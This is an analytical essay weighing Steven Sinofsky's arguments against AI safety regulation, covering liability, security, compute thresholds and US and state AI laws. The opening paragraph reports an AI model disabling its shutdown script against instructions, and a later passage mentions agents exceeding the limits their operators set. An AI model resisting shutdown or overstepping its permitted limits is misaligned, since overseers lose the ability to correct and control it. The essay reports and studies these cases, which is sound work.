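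In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of simple maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down partway through. In seven of 100 runs the model disabled the shutdown script, although Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Training that rewards finishing tasks could produce this behaviour without anything like a fear of death. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared once they made clear that the shutdown took priority. Palisade later tested several companies' models and still found interference in some cases, despite explicit instructions against it. Sinofsky could fairly attribute the original result to a badly worded instruction, but that instruction led a system to disable its own off switch, whereas a badly worded spreadsheet formula gives a wrong number.

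Researchers do sometimes read too much into such results. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming" with 1970s experiments that tried to teach apes language. They thought both relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and described behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires without good grounds. This is the most useful version of Sinofsky's complaint because researchers can act on it by varying the instructions, reporting how often the behaviour occurs and trying the simplest explanation first. Behaviour that survives those checks is a hazard whether or not people call it scheming.

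Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, rejects anthropomorphism but still fears AI. According to CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* (2026), he wrote in a September 2026 essay that AI has no feelings and should not have rights, and that trying to develop conscious AI would be catastrophic for humanity. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes his warning that AI could become a "catastrophic threat to human civilization" without an urgent public debate. He considers treating software as a person one of the dangers.

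Sinofsky came closest to discussing loss of control in 2023, when he responded to the executive order on AI. The order listed abilities that would make a model a serious security risk, including helping people make weapons of mass destruction, automating hacking and evading human control through deception. Sinofsky called these concerns worrisome and legitimate on their face, but dismissed them because weaker models and the internet "already" did all these things. That is a reasonable point about weapons information. But the internet has never evaded its operators' control by deceiving them, so his reply does not address the concern that matters most to safety advocates.

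### Who answers for the harm

If AI is a tool and people answer for what they do with tools, then existing law already covers AI. Sinofsky wrote in 2023 that he had long argued this. A doctor could never escape a lawsuit over a bad diagnosis by saying that "the computer did it", and he sees no reason for AI to change that. Discrimination is likewise illegal with or without AI. He thinks special rules would do harm because insurers would charge professionals more for using AI, lawyers would find it easier to sue them, and cautious professions would avoid it. He returned to the subject in July 2026 in *AI Doesn’t Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). His firm, a16z, similarly argues in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should apply to people who use AI to break the law.

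This position is strong for ordinary harms. Jeffrey Snover, a software engineer on a fellowship at Harvard, agrees that plenty of law already deals with unsafe products. But in *Steelmanning AI Policy with the AI Rosetta Stone*, Snover (2026) thinks that courts can measure one person's loss well but have no good way to weigh it against the benefits the product brought everyone else. His criticism should worry AI companies at least as much as safety advocates, since it implies that existing law may punish a useful product too heavily.

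Legal liability deters companies too little when the possible harm far exceeds what they are worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $1 billion, because a court can take no more than the company has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is one reason governments impose safety rules on nuclear plants instead of relying on lawsuits. In the extreme case of extinction, the company would face no liability because nobody would be left to sue.

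Criminal law may also be difficult to apply to an AI agent's actions. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an AI agent breaks into a system that its operator did not mean it to access, there may be no person with the required intent. The victim could still sue the operator for negligence under existing law, but courts would have to decide how much care an operator owes when it cannot fully predict what its agent will do.

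Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer, has a more basic objection. Sinofsky had recommended Mowshowitz's commentary on the executive order to his own readers. Replying to others who wanted to regulate only the uses of AI, Mowshowitz argued that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous whatever use its maker intends. Thieves may copy it, or users may remove its safeguards. If its goals differ from the intended ones, it may do harm during testing, before anyone puts it to use. Governments already treat dangerous pathogens this way, requiring laboratories to get permission to hold them however good their research plans are. The argument applies only to sufficiently capable models. Sinofsky's rule is enough for a model that can only draft emails, and nobody needs a licence to own one.

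### Speed and scale in computer security

Capable models have so far had their clearest effect in computer security, which Sinofsky discussed in "Armageddon by Anthropomorphism" in August 2026. In its published summary, he says that AI changes the speed and scale of computer security but not "the fundamental nature of the problem".

Several security experts see the same continuity, including Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who halted the WannaCry attack in 2017. WannaCry illustrates what has stayed the same. It spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, on machines whose owners had not installed the fix. Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, agrees that attackers had the advantage long before AI. But in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026), he thinks AI has enlarged it enormously. He describes an attacker whose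 automated system tests and uses known flaws against tens of thousands of targets over lunch, while an airport still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the software that depends on it.

A change in speed alone can reverse an outcome. Suppose that after a flaw is discovered, defenders need 20 days to repair it and attackers need 30 days to exploit it. The defenders are safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, every such flaw leaves the defenders exposed for 19 days, although the nature of the problem has not changed. AI can also favour defenders, who can use it to find flaws before they release a product and to repair them sooner. Sinofsky's summary is therefore compatible with security becoming much better or much worse.

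In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) expects the change in speed to matter well beyond software. He compares AI to the industrial revolution, which let people use energy on a scale their bodies could not supply. AI does the same for mental work, and he says society's systems assume that thinking happens at a human pace. Models are now finding a flood of software flaws, and he expects the same to happen in other systems of rules. Tax codes would be an obvious candidate. Schneier's argument doesn't assume that AI has a human-like mind, so the charge of anthropomorphism doesn't apply to it.

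The tool argument fits attacks that people order well, but in the containment failures that developers disclosed in 2026, AI agents exceeded the limits their operators had set. Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, called these events "our clearest fire alarm yet". The columnist Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, thinks the public should worry instead about the people behind the systems. The two views are closer than they look, because if careless developers are the danger, that is a reason to supervise them. Sinofsky's claim that people are responsible for technology gives no reason to exempt its builders from supervision.

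In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models and agreed, as a best guess, that the current risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Sinofsky can cite that against anyone who says today's models are about to destroy the world. But METR based its judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and that reason weakens as models become more capable.

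## Have safety advocates had too much influence on policy?

Sinofsky also objects to how officials came to write AI rules. In his November 2023 essay on President Biden's executive order, he says that "technology doomsayers" had gained influence with the White House and that large companies had shaped the order to shut out rivals. He argues that people who believe in an existential risk should have to persuade Congress.

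Sinofsky seems to have published nothing about effective altruism or about SB 1047, the California bill that Martin Casado, his colleague at Andreessen Horowitz, fought. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm, has been much harsher than Sinofsky about people who fear AI, but those are Andreessen's opinions.

Sinofsky blames both doomsayers and big business for the order. He describes the kind of alliance that the economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983, though he doesn't use Yandle's terms. Yandle's example was the laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell more illegal liquor. If Sinofsky is right, the sincerity of safety advocates does not justify the rules they ask for.

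### Who had the ear of the White House

Sinofsky named no doomsayers, but reporters had already begun to trace one network of AI advisers. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

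Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so critics saw a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it expected no particular worldview. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert, which is too strong because Politico learned of many of the placements from Horizon's own website.

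The think tank RAND provides better evidence for Sinofsky, because its staff worked on the order. He had particularly blamed doomsayers for Section 4, which dealt with safety and security. In a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cites a later Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on Section 4. In October 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023).

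Some of this evidence deserves less weight. Cruz was making a partisan case, and he spent much of his letter accusing the Biden administration of censorship. RAND said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions. The October gift also supported a graduate school and a centre for research on China. Even so, Sinofsky guessed well, since people who worried about catastrophe did help to write the section he disliked most.

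It is harder to say whether safety advocates had too much influence. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces a similar connection through Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI. He came from a Georgetown University centre that depended almost entirely on funding from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan replied that he had obeyed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. As the article acknowledges, donors often support people who already agree with them, so a grant does not show that the donor changed anyone's mind.

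The White House also listened to people who considered extinction risk a distraction. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that the fear of cataclysmic AI was "speculative science fiction". He had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights a year earlier. The order's long passages on discrimination, privacy and consumers draw more on that tradition than on effective altruism.

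Much of the safety movement's influence was public. Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)* quotes the policy analyst Gregory Allen, who explains Washington's sudden urgency about AI by citing first ChatGPT and then the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Opponents could read and answer that statement, unlike a private draft. But the heads of the leading AI companies had also signed it, and Sinofsky thought he knew their motives.

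### The compute threshold

Sinofsky's main example of regulatory capture was the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. He likened it to an old spreadsheet limit, asked where the number had come from, and admitted that he had "no idea". He guessed that people testifying before Congress had proposed it because it would not interfere with their own plans.

The guess may have been partly right. The figure had appeared that July in the appendix to "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper that gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* points out that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. Their co-authors included academics and safety researchers, so this was the sort of alliance that Sinofsky suspected. But no public document seems to show who put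 the number into the order, and there is an innocent explanation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. Anyone who wanted to exempt existing models and cover the next generation would have chosen a similar figure.

A rough calculation shows who could have crossed the threshold. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the work would take

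10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. A company that can spend so much on one training run can afford to write a report.

The report had to cover the developer's training plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The developer needed no licence and did not have to wait for approval. Sinofsky says only the largest companies could cope with the 29 senior officials the order names. But those officials sat on a council that coordinated the government's own work, and developers had to report only to the Department of Commerce.

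He also treats the threshold as a hard-coded limit, but the order told the Commerce Department to set the technical criteria and update them regularly, and the 10^26 figure applied only until it did so. Still, Sinofsky was right that such numbers go out of date. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $140 million today will cost $35 million in five years, and the threshold will begin to apply to smaller companies. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let a developer build an equally capable model while staying below the threshold.

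Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was among the first models that Epoch AI estimated to have exceeded 10^26 operations in training. Leading developers rarely publish how much computation they use in training, so there is no exact count of the models now above that level. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028.

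Zvi Mowshowitz, answering the order's critics in general, thought that many were reacting to a request for reports as if it were a ban. He found only a long list of studies by agencies and some mild duties for a few giant companies. Yet he took the fear of a slippery slope seriously, because he thinks regulation has grown in this way in other fields and done great harm. He also said openly that the order laid groundwork for regulating computing power, which he favours. So Sinofsky was right about where some of the order's supporters hoped it would lead.

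President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had not led to the restrictions Sinofsky expected by the time President Trump revoked it. Sinofsky had called it "a safe bet" that within 270 days agencies would send the White House a pile of recommendations to curtail AI tools. He was especially worried about open models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2024, the Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting those models and recommended monitoring instead.

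Whether such rules protect large companies depends on who has to comply. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that rules for frontier models burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not start-ups. Raji was worried about licensing, which threatens competition more because a newcomer can't start without permission. The big companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress to require licences, whereas Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because the idea "looks like picking winners".

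Sinofsky had offered a less sinister explanation of companies' behaviour. In a May 2023 social media post, he wrote that a company facing calls for regulation can fight them, or can appear to give in and work with regulators to find the least disruptive path (Sinofsky, 2023). A company that works with regulators may only be limiting the damage to itself.

### Persuading a legislature

Sinofsky's complaint that the executive order bypassed democratic debate holds even if no group had undue influence over it. Congress debates a bill in public, he argues, but an executive order leaves no record of who wanted what. Opponents can challenge the president's authority to issue it but not its merits. The next president can also cancel it, as Trump did with this one. Sinofsky compares this to building a product under constant threat of a reorganisation.

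Safety advocates took their case to the California legislature. The final version of the bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three co-sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* describes a woman who was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. A few months later, she heard that he had been thinking hard about how to help.

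The bill passed both chambers with overwhelming majorities, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. His reasoning resembled Sinofsky's criticism of the threshold.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which counts against the claim that large companies wanted such rules to keep out rivals. Anthropic helped to shape the bill, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* describes the results as compromises that somewhat weakened its protections. Opponents misrepresented several provisions, including which developers the bill covered, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out.

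Opponents of AI regulation also have plenty of money. AI companies and their supporters put hundreds of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections, as Schneier notes in *Entries Tagged "regulation"*. Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch Leading the Future, one of the main campaign groups, in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from several backers. Open Philanthropy's initial grant for the Horizon fellows was about $3 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because Open Philanthropy gave far more to think tanks, and one well-informed person helping to draft a bill may achieve more than many television advertisements. The industry is also divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But if organised money distorts AI policy, it does so on Sinofsky's side too, and he does not seem to have written about that.

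Three states have since passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

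SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but put its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York uses the same revenue figure. A start-up with a very large model but little revenue therefore avoids most of the duties, so these laws are harder to describe as a barrier to newcomers than the 2023 order was. Some sceptics have also come to support them. Wiblin reports that Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, opposed SB 1047 but supports SB 53. Ball still warns that premature rules are hard to undo and could cause the outcomes they are meant to prevent.

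Legislators can support the new laws without expecting human extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its list of causes includes a model evading its developer's control, a danger Sinofsky did not address in 2023. Safety advocates have now done much of what he asked of them, though he could reply that majorities make mistakes and that Congress, the legislature he had in mind, has passed no comparable law.

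### Control without a law

The federal government's conduct in 2026 fits Sinofsky's complaint about executive power better than Biden's order did. A federal order in June 2026 ruled out licensing, but officials had already begun to influence who could use particular models. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The government also used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had faced different processes within weeks, with no published standard for either. The administration refused to publish its long-awaited framework on access to frontier models, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*.

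In 2023 Sinofsky complained that executive orders deal with what the government can regulate, not what it should. Brad Smith of Microsoft described the same problem three years later. *The problem with US AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Smith thought officials were right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk, but said they had found only one usable tool, export control. Legal experts doubted that the government's decision would have survived a challenge, because export controls were not designed for models that the public uses over the internet. Smith concluded that the government needs a light set of rules that still lets it act. His account suggests that officials who lack a suitable law may improvise instead of leaving an industry alone, which complicates Sinofsky's advice to wait.

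Sinofsky drew on the history of encryption again in his September 2026 essay on government control of AI. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, recounts how the National Security Agency and later the FBI sought authority over cryptographic research for decades, until the Clinton administration relaxed export controls on encryption around 2000.

Those controls damaged security. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export software only with weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used spare time on workplace computers to find one in eight days and read a message from the export version of Netscape's browser. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys in the American version were 2^88 times harder to guess. The rule had ended by 2015,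 but researchers found that year that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

This is a strong argument against letting security agencies set technical limits to suit themselves, but a weaker one against the AI safety movement, which did not exist at the time. The encryption rules made products less secure, whereas a duty to report safety tests does not change the model. The rules were also hard to enforce, and Sinofsky recalls people printing the forbidden code on T-shirts. A frontier model needs a data centre full of specialised chips, which is much easier for a government to find.

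Some safety advocates want governments to use that advantage. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila interviews David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped establish the UK's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. Krueger thinks human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. He wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities, and suggests that the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, would do most of the enforcing.

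The proposal partly answers the suspicion of a power grab. A licensing system lets officials choose who may build powerful AI, whereas a ban on making advanced chips would also prevent the governments enforcing it from getting new ones for their own projects. Krueger is also critical of official AI safety work, and has called many of its methods "silly". But somebody would still have to inspect the factories and punish cheating, and companies and governments would keep the chips they already have. Unless an agreement covered those chips too, it would preserve the lead of the organisations that Sinofsky accuses of seeking an advantage.
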